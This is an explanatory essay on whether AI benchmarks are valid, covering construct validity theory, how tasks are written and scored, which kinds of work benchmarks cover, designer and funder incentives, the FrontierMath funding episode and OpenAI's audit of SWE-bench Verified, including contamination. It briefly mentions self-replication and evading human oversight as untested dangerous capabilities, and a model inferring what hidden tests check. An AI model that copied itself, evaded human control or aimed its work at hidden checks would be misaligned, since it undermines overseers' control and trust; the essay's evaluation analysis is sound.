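# Do AI benchmark tasks measure what matters? Task design, authorship and validity

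## What a benchmark is and what makes it valid

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the tasks to a model, add up the results, and treat the total as evidence of what the model can do. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to the 1960s, when buyers compared computers by running the same programs on each machine. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation took up a similar method, in which competing teams trained systems on shared data and sent them to a common referee for scoring.

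Those comparisons had narrow purposes, such as deciding which machine to buy. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that people now read benchmark scores as measures of broad abilities like reasoning, and that the scores influence which models organisations adopt and what researchers work on next. But a score depends on the decisions of the people who chose and wrote the tasks, as well as on the model.

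Nobody can observe an ability like reasoning directly. Psychologists call such a quality a construct, and a benchmark's tasks stand in for it. GSM8K, which researchers at OpenAI released in 2021, is a simple example. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, of the kind where a baker sells 48 rolls in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, and the model has to find the day's total. Scoring is by exact match, so only an answer of 72 earns the point, regardless of the working.

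A model with a high score on GSM8K can answer many GSM8K problems. To say that it can reason about mathematics is a broader claim, which needs its own support. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for such broader claims.

### Validity belongs to a claim

The idea of validity comes from psychological testing. The simplest way to validate a test is to compare its scores with an outside result that the tester cares about, called the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks but might use a block test because the score predicts something useful. This method works only where a trustworthy criterion exists. For qualities like anxiety,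 which had no such criterion, they described a procedure called construct validation.

They gave the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation becomes open to dispute when the tester says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because someone can reply that it measures academic ambition instead. The tester then has to look for evidence that would distinguish the two interpretations. In their example, the scores also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and have almost no relation to social class or career aims, which makes ambition a poor explanation.

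A model might do well on GSM8K because it can reason, or because the problems and their answers were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Testing it on new, similar problems helps distinguish these explanations, since a model that reasons should score nearly as well on them. Bean and colleagues cite a study that did this and found significant drops in performance, so memorization probably accounted for part of the original scores.

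In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give to test scores, not of the test itself. On this view, the claim "GSM8K is valid" is incomplete unless it specifies what the scores are taken to mean. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but have reservations about using the same scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

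A tester must still decide which evidence to collect. Kane complained in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) that the testing literature explained how to gather each type of evidence but gave little guidance on which type a particular case needed, so testers were free to gather whatever was easiest. He proposed writing out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, then looking for evidence where that reasoning is most doubtful. He kept to this approach in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), where he wrote that to validate a use of test scores is to evaluate how plausible the claims based on those scores are.

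*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises the reasoning as a chain of four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For example, a school might want to pick a maths tutor by GSM8K score.

- Scoring is the inference from what the model wrote to a mark. It breaks if the scoring program rejects "72 rolls" because the recorded answer is "72".
- Generalisation goes from these problems to others of the same sort, and the drop on fresh problems counts against it.
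- Extrapolation goes from word problems to the real work, which here includes explaining fractions to a child who has misunderstood them. A GSM8K score contains almost no information about that.
- The decision is the last step, and cost and the available alternatives come into it as well.

Strong evidence for one inference does not support the others. If a designer corrected every error in GSM8K's answer key, the school would know no more about how well a model tutors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly argues that reliable benchmarks are only a means to reliable estimates of what models can do.

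### Five kinds of evidence

Testers also sort evidence by kind, and five of the kinds matter most for AI.

Content validity is how fully the tasks cover the important parts of the construct. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up, and none concerned self-replication or evading human oversight. A regulator worried about losing control of AI systems would learn nothing about those two capabilities from these questions, however well written they were.

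Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the setting where people will use the model. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark in which models carry out shopping requests, collected from real people, on a mock website. This is closer to real use than a quiz about shopping would be, although no one spends real money.

Predictive validity is how well scores predict results outside the test. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that a person can handle on paper. Bean and colleagues argue that success on such problems would not predict how well a model performs on problems with larger numbers.

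Convergent validity means that a test's scores agree with scores from other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that they agree less with scores from tests of different constructs. Desai and colleagues examined both by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. Convergent validity was poor among safety benchmarks. Two benchmarks labeled "bias", or two labeled "refusal", often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders.

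Their clearest case on discriminant validity is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. One item mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks.

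These correlations are suggestive but not decisive. Desai and colleagues accept that bias may be several different things, in which case good tests of it could disagree. Their analysis also doesn't control for general ability, which may raise a strong model's scores on nearly every benchmark and so make benchmarks correlate even when they measure different things.

A more basic worry is that comparing benchmarks with each other proves little if all of them are doubtful. Desai and colleagues think that few benchmarks, if any, have had proper construct validation. Cronbach and Meehl were fairly relaxed about this sort of problem. They observed that people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then turned out to be more consistent than touch and to fit a physical theory of heat, and now nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. A field can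 start from a poor criterion and improve on it, but someone has to collect the further evidence.

### Two ways for a score to mislead

Messick names two main threats to construct validity and holds that both are present in every test. Construct underrepresentation means that the tasks leave out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct.

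Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming tasks, and its designers say the score measures the ability to do professional software work. A program called a verifier runs tests on the model's code to determine whether each answer passes. One task asks for a function that removes duplicate customer records.

Professional code lasts a long time, and other programmers will have to read it, repair it and add to it, so maintainability is a large part of doing the job well. The verifier only checks that the duplicates are gone. A tangled function of 300 lines earns the same point as a clear one of 20, so the score will not distinguish a model that writes tangled code from one that writes clean code. This omission is an example of construct underrepresentation. Adding 900 more tasks of the same type would make the score more precise, but it still would not measure maintainability.

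Now suppose that in 15 of the tasks the verifier checks for a function with a particular name, say `dedupe_customers`, which the instructions never mention. Both models write working code for the same 80 tasks, including these 15. Model A was trained on the original code and uses the expected names, so it scores 80. Model B chooses other sensible names, such as `remove_duplicates`, and scores 65. The 15-point gap is construct-irrelevant variance. Messick would call model B's trouble construct-irrelevant difficulty and model A's advantage construct-irrelevant easiness.

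A company that trusted the score would buy model A, and its programmers would struggle to maintain the model's code. The two faults need different repairs. Adding the function names to the instructions takes minutes, but measuring maintainability requires new tasks, perhaps ones in which the model must extend code it wrote earlier, and some agreement about what maintainable code is.

The way a benchmark collects and scores answers can similarly distort results. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks that used multiple choice, exact match on written answers, or a language model as judge. A shared format predicted similar model rankings more strongly than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. The scores seem to partly reflect how a model handles the format.

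What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct the test is meant to measure. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American maths teachers had adopted as a goal. The same applies to the function name. If every other function in a company's code followed an obvious naming pattern, working out the right name would be part of the job, and a model that ignored the pattern should lose the point. The designer therefore has to define the construct before anyone can judge whether the task is unfair.

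### How people make a benchmark

The work runs through seven steps, although in practice people go back and forth between them:

1. The designer settles the purpose: who will use the score, and for what decision.
2. The designer chooses the domain, meaning the range of work or knowledge that the tasks should cover.
3. The designer picks a source of tasks. It may be existing material such as exams and public code, or new tasks from people or language models.
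4. A task author writes or adapts each task, including the instructions and any files the model needs.
5. Someone sets up the scoring. For items, which are short questions, this usually means an answer key that records the correct answers. For longer work it may mean a verifier or a judge.
6. Reviewers attempt the tasks, check the answers, and repair or discard the bad ones.
7. The designer publishes scores with a claim about what they mean.

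In the coding example, maintainability was most likely left out at the second step. The problem with the hidden function name arose between the fourth and fifth steps, when whoever wrote the instructions failed to compare them with the tests. A reviewer who tried to solve the task from the instructions alone would probably have caught that problem, but wouldn't have noticed the missing maintainability, because each task looks fine by itself.

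Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish a loose starting idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. In their view, machine-learning practitioners appear to jump from the loose idea to the instrument with little or no definition in between. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that when documentation leaves the construct implicit, it is also hard for others to say clearly what they think is wrong with a benchmark.

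Even careful designers have to trade depth against breadth. Long, realistic tasks take a lot of time, so a benchmark can include only a few, which cover less of the domain. Messick described this trade-off in practical examinations for people, and it applies equally to AI benchmarks built from long tasks.

The designer, the task author and the reviewer may be one person or three separate groups. For GSM8K, researchers designed the benchmark, annotators wrote problems from a varied set of prompts, and human annotators tested the data before release. School testing divides the labour further. Huff, Nichols and Schneider (2025), in *Designing and Developing Educational Assessments*, describe a process in which subject experts such as teachers take part, reviewers check the items against set criteria, and students try them out. Analysts then work out how difficult each item is and how well it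 separates stronger students from weaker ones (its discrimination). Huff and colleagues criticise the traditional arrangement, in which the item writers finish their work and hand it to the analysts, and the two teams keep separate specifications for the same test.

This division of labour reflects two different skills. Knowledge of a field lets a task author recognise which problems matter and get the answers right. Skill in test writing lets them write clear, fair tasks that separate strong candidates from weak ones. An experienced cardiologist can write a question with a correct answer and still give it away by making the correct option twice as long as the others. A practised question writer with no medical training would avoid that mistake, but might well record the wrong treatment as correct.

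Research on writing test items goes back to the early 1920s, but work on developing and validating them has remained limited, according to Rodriguez in *Selected Response Item Development*, who cites another specialist's view that good item writing is a literary form that hasn't received due recognition. A benchmark designer who reports that doctors or physicists wrote the tasks gives a reason to trust the answer key. The designer would have to find out separately whether those experts could write good questions, by trying the tasks on people or models and looking at the results.

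## How designers decide what to measure

Designers choose what to measure before anyone writes a task, and a skilled task author can do little to repair a poor choice. A review by Bean and colleagues provides the broadest evidence on how designers choose. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model narrowed them to 522, and 29 specialists kept 445 that presented a benchmark.

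Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the construct they meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested; "harmlessness" is a typical example. So only about four in ten benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept.

Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a plain-English request, while 40.7% had at least a few invented tasks, such as made-up conversations followed by questions about what each speaker believes. In 12.3% of benchmarks, all the tasks came from convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is easy to get. A further 27.0% used it for part of the benchmark.

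Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. The standard for this evidence was low, since authors could meet it by suggesting that their design captured what users wanted better than earlier benchmarks did. Only 23 papers compared their scores with results from a more realistic setting.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Pairs of reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. That average covers 30 questions, including easy ones like whether the benchmark is publicly available. Agreement was 0.073 on whether a paper defined its construct at all. The two reviewers gave the same answer to that question for 54% of papers, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Agreement was also poor on the sampling method (0.122), on how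 closely tasks matched real use (0.146) and on evidence of validity (0.305).

Bean and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that some of their own categories needed better definitions. Many papers may also describe their constructs so loosely that two specialists can reasonably disagree about whether the constructs are defined. Either way, the review safely supports only the rough conclusion that unclear constructs are common and complete real-world tasks are rare. The review also misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are influential.

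### The trouble with general ability

The reviewers classed 321 benchmarks as tests of a general capability, such as reasoning, and 118 as tests of a specific application. Raji and colleagues made the first full case against general tests in 2021. Their paper's title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. After walking through rooms of oddly sorted objects, he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

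The argument is roughly that a general ability has to work across an open-ended range of tasks, while a benchmark holds a limited set that particular people collected for their own reasons. Nothing guarantees that the included tasks resemble the ones left out, so a high score supports a claim about the included tasks and not much more. Adding tasks doesn't solve this, because the set is still limited.

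A benchmark's finite size does not by itself make it invalid, since every exam samples from a domain larger than itself. An examiner can learn something about how a person will drive for decades from a forty-minute driving test. But the examiner knows what the domain is (public roads) and chooses a route to cover it. Raji and colleagues make a stronger argument when they describe how designers picked tasks for general benchmarks. SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tasks from 2019, was meant to measure general language understanding, and its designers chose the tasks from proposals that other researchers submitted after a public call. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". Without a defined domain and a rule for drawing tasks from it, nobody can work out how far the score generalizes beyond the tasks tested.

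Later writers disagree about how much this rules out. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) argues that narrow benchmarks cannot characterise broad capabilities, even when researchers combine them. It accepts that scores often predict performance on similar test sets, so well that an unexpected drop can be a sign of contamination. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues instead that the limit depends on how well each inference from a score is justified. That seems the better view, because it allows a designer to support a broader claim with more evidence. It also makes designers responsible for providing that evidence, and they usually haven't provided any.

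Defenders of broad tests usually argue that the tests track progress, even if they don't measure general ability. This is a more modest claim than the ones critics attack. Raji and colleagues, who are among the critics, do not deny that benchmarks are useful, but to learn what a system can do they would add other methods, such as audits and test suites aimed at particular behaviours.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues heard much the same from benchmark users in *More than Marketing?* (2024), for which they interviewed 19 practitioners in research, product development and policy that September. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. One academic said his job would be impossible without benchmarks, because everyone in the field knows they are all measuring the same thing. Another researcher said that a public dataset draws technical people to a problem, so the existence of a benchmark can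 be enough to spur work in a subfield.

The product and policy people mostly wanted to know whether a model was good enough to use. A bad benchmark score could stop a project, but a good one was rarely enough to settle that question. A software developer said, "I've never seen someone launch or not launch" on the strength of a benchmark. A doctoral student working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice results did not carry over well to the clinic. The users happiest with their benchmarks worked on speech recognition, where the standard score counts the words a system gets wrong, which is close to what anyone would want to know about a transcript.

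Nineteen interviews can't establish how common these views are, especially since all the interviewees were in the United States and many were found through personal contacts. The interviews also date from a time when multiple-choice tests dominated the discussion, but the distinction between comparing models and judging whether one is adequate is still relevant. A hospital choosing between two models may need to reject both, which a ranking alone can't tell it to do, although some defenders of benchmarks argue that rankings are all a benchmark needs to supply.

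### Which work the tasks cover

Designers who want to measure useful work have an advantage over those who want to measure reasoning, because they can use government lists of jobs. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used such a list in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* to see what work designers had left out. They examined 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser.

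They first mapped human work using O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The map has 23 job families, such as legal work or management, which are divided into occupations and then into concrete tasks like preparing journal entries. They took the number of workers and the median pay for each occupation from labour statistics. A second map covered skills, such as getting information or dealing with other people.

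The larger benchmarks contained thousands of near-identical tasks, so the researchers sampled from them in small batches until new batches stopped adding new kinds of work. That left 10,288 tasks. They gave GPT-5 the maps and the instructions for each task, and asked it to list every branch the task belonged to. They then counted the tasks on each branch and compared the counts with employment.

The tasks were concentrated in the computer and mathematical job family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management got 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%. Wang and colleagues classed 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, so a lack of computer work doesn't explain either gap. On the skills map, the tasks clustered around getting information and working with computers. Very few involved dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job. Together, the 43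 benchmarks covered 56.5% of the map of job families. GDPval, a set of 220 tasks that OpenAI built by starting from a list of occupations, had the best coverage for its size.

Wang and colleagues give two accounts of how they checked a language model's sorting of tasks, and the details don't match. In the main text, two human annotators checked 90 examples, with agreement of 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 examples from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. The error rate is around one in ten in both accounts. In the appendix version, the students graded answers the model had already given, which tends to produce more agreement than sorting the tasks afresh. Some tasks also have no single right category, such as building a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or programming.

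Errors of that size couldn't turn 0.3% into a fair share for legal work. The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limit. Wang and colleagues included only tests in which a system acts in an interactive environment, which excludes the many question-and-answer tests in other fields. They acknowledge that some neglected fields already have plenty of these simpler tasks. They also sampled only 300 tasks each from a benchmark of 16,833 office tasks and one of 2,294 programming tasks, so the percentages describe a selection of benchmarks more than the total stock of tasks.

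### Is convenience the reason?

Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" has shaped the choice of what to measure more than employment or economic value has. In their view, designers favour work they can describe in a short written instruction and check automatically. A programming task can be described briefly, and a verifier can check the result by running the code. Designers can't do either with advice to a manager about whether to close a branch office, and the results of that advice might take two years to show.

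The reading is plausible, and the review by Bean and colleagues gives it some indirect support. Designers who score by exact match with a recorded answer will look for questions that have exact answers. Of the benchmarks in the review, 81.3% used this method for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else.

But Wang and colleagues never measured how easy tasks in each field are to specify or check. They inferred the designers' motive from where the tasks are, and other motives would produce the same pattern. Most people who build these benchmarks are programmers, who can tell a realistic coding task from an unrealistic one but would struggle to do that for a property dispute. AI companies also sell coding tools, so they have a commercial reason to care about code.

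Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing fields that are equally digital but differ in how easily a program can check the work. In bookkeeping, for example, a program can check that the accounts balance, but contract negotiation has no comparable test. If designers neglect both fields equally, ease of checking can't be the main cause, and the designers' own background would seem more important. Better scoring methods would help if the work is neglected because it is hard to check, but if the cause is the designers' background, benchmark projects would need to bring in people who know the neglected fields.

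### What matters depends on the purpose

Even if convenience did drive the choice of tasks, coding would not necessarily get too much weight, because the right weight depends on what the score is for. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) pass on a list of four purposes: helping engineers improve a model, helping a buyer choose one, deciding whether a system is ready for deployment, and finding out generally what a model can do. A set of tasks that serves one of these purposes well may serve another badly.

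An invented example shows how much the results can depend on the weights. Model A completes 90% of coding tasks and 40% of all other office tasks, while Model B completes 70% and 60%. Each model's overall score is the average of its two success rates, weighted by how much each kind of work counts.

| Weight on coding | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6%, its share of US employment | 43.8% | 60.8% |
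| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 80%, perhaps right for a software laboratory | 80% | 68% |

The models are the same in every row, but model A wins when coding counts for more than half and model B wins when it counts for less.

Employment shares are a sensible starting point for forecasting how AI will affect jobs, and the top row is the relevant one. For a question about economic output, shares of total wages would work better than head counts, and they would give management more weight. A forecast for the next two years might count only the digital part of each job.

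Someone tracking how quickly AI speeds up AI research needs different weights. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and reading the results, and it employs a tiny fraction of the workforce. A benchmark weighted by employment would almost ignore it, so the concentration on computing that Wang and colleagues criticise may be about right for this purpose. (They acknowledge that software skill can also speed up work in other fields.) The computing tasks still have to match the research, though, and choosing which experiment to run is a much larger part of it than repairing a bug that someone else has described.

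Employment data can't guide the choice of tests for dangerous capabilities, because no occupation in a government database consists of copying oneself to another computer and avoiding human control. Averages are also the wrong summary of these capabilities. A model that fails 99 harmful tasks and succeeds at one would have a reassuring score of 1%, but it may be dangerous because of that one task. An evaluator of danger would also want to know the best a model can do with many attempts and good tools, whereas a customer cares more about its typical performance.

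Deciding what to measure is simplest for a company choosing a model, because it can weight tasks according to its own workload. One practitioner interviewed by Hardy and colleagues said that to find out which model suits a task, you basically have to test models on that task. Several other interviewees were building private benchmarks for this reason.

We can't judge whether a benchmark ignores what matters until we know what its score is for. Designers could make that clearer. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria for a good benchmark. Those for the design stage include describing the intended users or uses, explaining how knowing about the tested ability helps in the real world, and saying how people should not use the score. A designer who wrote down how the score should not be used before collecting any tasks would probably choose different tasks.

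### What designers stand to gain

Few of the rewards for designing a benchmark depend on whether it measures something useful. In research, the first reward is publication. An AI team leader told Hardy and colleagues that an academic paper which doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published, and a doctoral student said that "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher". Both were describing pressure on people who build models, but that pressure also determines what those people want from a benchmark: it should be cheap to run and give a single number that other researchers recognise. Designers who supply such a benchmark can expect citations, but they will publish fewer papers if they spend a year finding out whether its scores predict anything outside the test.

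Benchmark designers gain even more when an AI company adopts their benchmark. Developers commonly report benchmark scores when they release a model, and Branford and Kraft describe how the top scorers get downloads, citations and public trust. They cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the team behind the company's Llama 4 models had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Companies also choose which scores to announce, so a designer who wants their benchmark included has a reason to avoid subjects in which every leading model does badly for uninteresting reasons, or in which scoring takes a week of a lawyer's time.

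Esposito and Zhang (2026) analyse this incentive in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. In their economic model, firms can put effort into shifting a benchmark towards tasks that suit their own systems, and the return on that effort grows with the stakes attached to the score. Firms can do this without falsifying results, by influencing which abilities the benchmark includes and when the designers retire an unflattering set of tasks. The model shows that firms would have a motive, but it contains no evidence of how often they act on it.

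#### The demand for hard tests

Esposito and Zhang also explain why designers keep making harder tests. In their model, the power of item *j* to distinguish between the best current systems is

*d<sub>j</sub>* = φ(*θ<sub>j</sub>* − *c*)(1 − *z<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the item's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best systems, and *z<sub>j</sub>* runs from 0 to 1 according to how far developers have already seen the item or tuned their systems to it. φ is highest when difficulty equals capability and falls as the two diverge, because an item that every leading model solves, or every one fails, gives results that don't distinguish between them. As *c* rises, existing items become too easy and designers have to write harder ones. Systems passed the human level on SuperGLUE about eighteen months after its release.

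Esposito and Zhang call the weighted sum of these values the benchmark's validity. Psychologists use the term more broadly, because an item can separate models well while testing something no user needs. Relevance enters the sum only as a weight on each item, and someone has to choose the weights.

Designers who look for hard items can therefore overlook useful ones. If the leading models match between 97% and 99.9% of invoices to the right orders, a benchmark designer will probably consider the task solved and drop it. For a company with a million invoices a year, that range is the difference between 30,000 mistakes and 1,000. A very difficult geometry problem is a better benchmark item by the formula, even though the company has no use for it.

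#### Who pays

Hard tests are expensive to make, so the designer needs a funder. Epoch AI, a research organisation, made FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems written by specialists. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of just over 25%. According to Epoch AI, models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini scored below 2% at the time. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding before the day of the announcement, and that mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised.

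According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the organisation saw a need for harder mathematical tests, approached several potential funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owns the problems and has access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI kept for independent testing. In comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and argued that AI companies benefit greatly from test sets their models have never seen.

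That last argument is right about a company's private use of a test, since a company that trains on its own test mostly misleads itself. It is weaker for a score in a product announcement, which is meant for outsiders. The holdout set was the proper way to address this concern, but it wasn't ready. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, told readers he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout problems.

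OpenAI's secret funding gave readers a good reason to wait for an independent result, but it doesn't show that the problems were poor or that OpenAI trained on them. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far when they say that behaviour of this kind invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation. Nothing in Epoch AI's account suggests that OpenAI persuaded it to choose mathematics, either. Demand from buyers still affects what gets measured, in a more ordinary way. Epoch AI had an idea for a test, and the test was built at that scale because an AI company wanted to buy it. A designer with an equally good plan for testing how models handle tenancy disputes would also have to find a customer.

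Firms that sell expert labour have a different interest, because they gain when the industry comes to believe that only experts can write a worthwhile test. Scale AI, whose business includes supplying AI developers with data from human specialists, produced Humanity's Last Exam with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It consists of extremely hard academic questions with definite answers. Its makers make the fairly careful claim, quoted by Branford and Kraft, that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions".

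The same interest is also present in the research on this subject. Esposito and Zhang argue that only about the top 1% of evaluators can write the hardest items. They support this with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a firm that recruits such people for AI companies. On average these workers earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The figures show that micro1's clients pay extra for difficult work, but not that the items are any better as a result. Esposito and Zhang list the relationship between an evaluator's credentials and the difficulty of the items as an open question.

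## Tasks taken from existing code and exams

Designers who can't pay specialists to write new tasks can use problems people have already solved. Software projects keep public records of their bugs and fixes, and examiners publish past exams with the answers. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 38.2% of benchmarks took at least some tasks from human exams or other existing sources. This material is cheap and often realistic, but the people who produced it were fixing programs or licensing doctors and had no reason to consider how to grade a machine's answers.

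### How a bug report becomes a task

SWE-bench, which researchers released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Someone who finds a bug opens an issue, which is a written report. A programmer then proposes a repair, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. The designers collected merged pull requests from 12 open-source projects in the Python language, keeping those that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Each one supplied the three parts of a task:

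- The text of the issue became the prompt. The model gets it along with the code as it stood just before the repair.
- The merged change became the reference solution, or "gold patch". The model doesn't see it, and its own code need not look the same.
- The project's tests became the verifier. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Others passed already and should still pass, which shows that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

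The model solves the task only if its code passes both groups of tests, which it can't see.

In the first version of SWE-bench, some issues were too vague to act on, and some tests failed on correct code. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each, and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then routinely quoted scores on it when they launched models.

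Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's problems were faulty despite screening. They based this on checking 40 of the 85 problems that five leading systems had all failed, 14 of which they judged invalid.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later, larger audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

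| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict about how the code is written | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests of features that nobody asked for | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

The last column gives a better idea of the state of the benchmark. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a strong model kept failing them, which made problems that reject correct answers more likely to be included. The rate in the other 362 is probably much lower, but OpenAI didn't audit them, so 16% is a minimum if its reviewers judged correctly. A sample of failures is also unlikely to reveal tests that are too easy to pass.

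One of the overly strict tests comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its pyreverse tool draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user filed an issue complaining that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and asked for the diagram to show `a : String`. The programmer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name, although the issue doesn't mention it. A model could make pyreverse draw the right diagram and still fail, because the test file stops with an import error before it checks anything. This is a real benchmark example of the `dedupe_customers` problem described in the first section.

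The other main fault appears in a task from SymPy, a library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers *x* such that *x<sup>n</sup>* leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. A user reported that it missed the answer *x* = 0 whenever *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, 289 (17 × 17) and 0<sup>5</sup> both leave no remainder when divided by 17, but the function left 0 out of its list of fifth roots of 289.

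A model can add the missing case fairly easily, but the pull request that fixed this bug also resolved two other issues. Its summary mentions new support for non-prime values of *p*. The tests cover all three issues, although the prompt includes only one. OpenAI says models often fixed the bug described in the prompt but failed the tests for the other two issues. Adding the function's name to the Pylint prompt and the two missing issues to the SymPy prompt would repair both tasks.

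### Contamination

OpenAI also complained of contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2, and concluded that the solution should include it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A model with equally good reasoning about the bug, but no training data about later versions of Django, would have failed.

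To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the solution and 15 turns to draw out details, and another model checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced parts of the problem or its solution for at least some tasks.

The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest memorization. Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and produced the gist of the issue and the corrected line of code, which is hard to explain except by memorization. GPT-5.2 got a hint about a missing username and recalled a two-line check that also covers a missing password. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model placed the lines too early in the function, where they would block some valid logins.

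The third example is weaker. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from memory, but the comment was in the old code, which every model receives with the task, and the repair deleted it. The quote shows that Claude had seen the project, but it may not have seen the repair.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model remembered, so we can't work out how much contamination added to any model's score. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites an earlier attempt to measure the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of short programming problems. Performance differed by between 32% and 62.5% between the problems most similar to the training data and those least similar. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, since the kinds of problem that appear most often online may also be easier.

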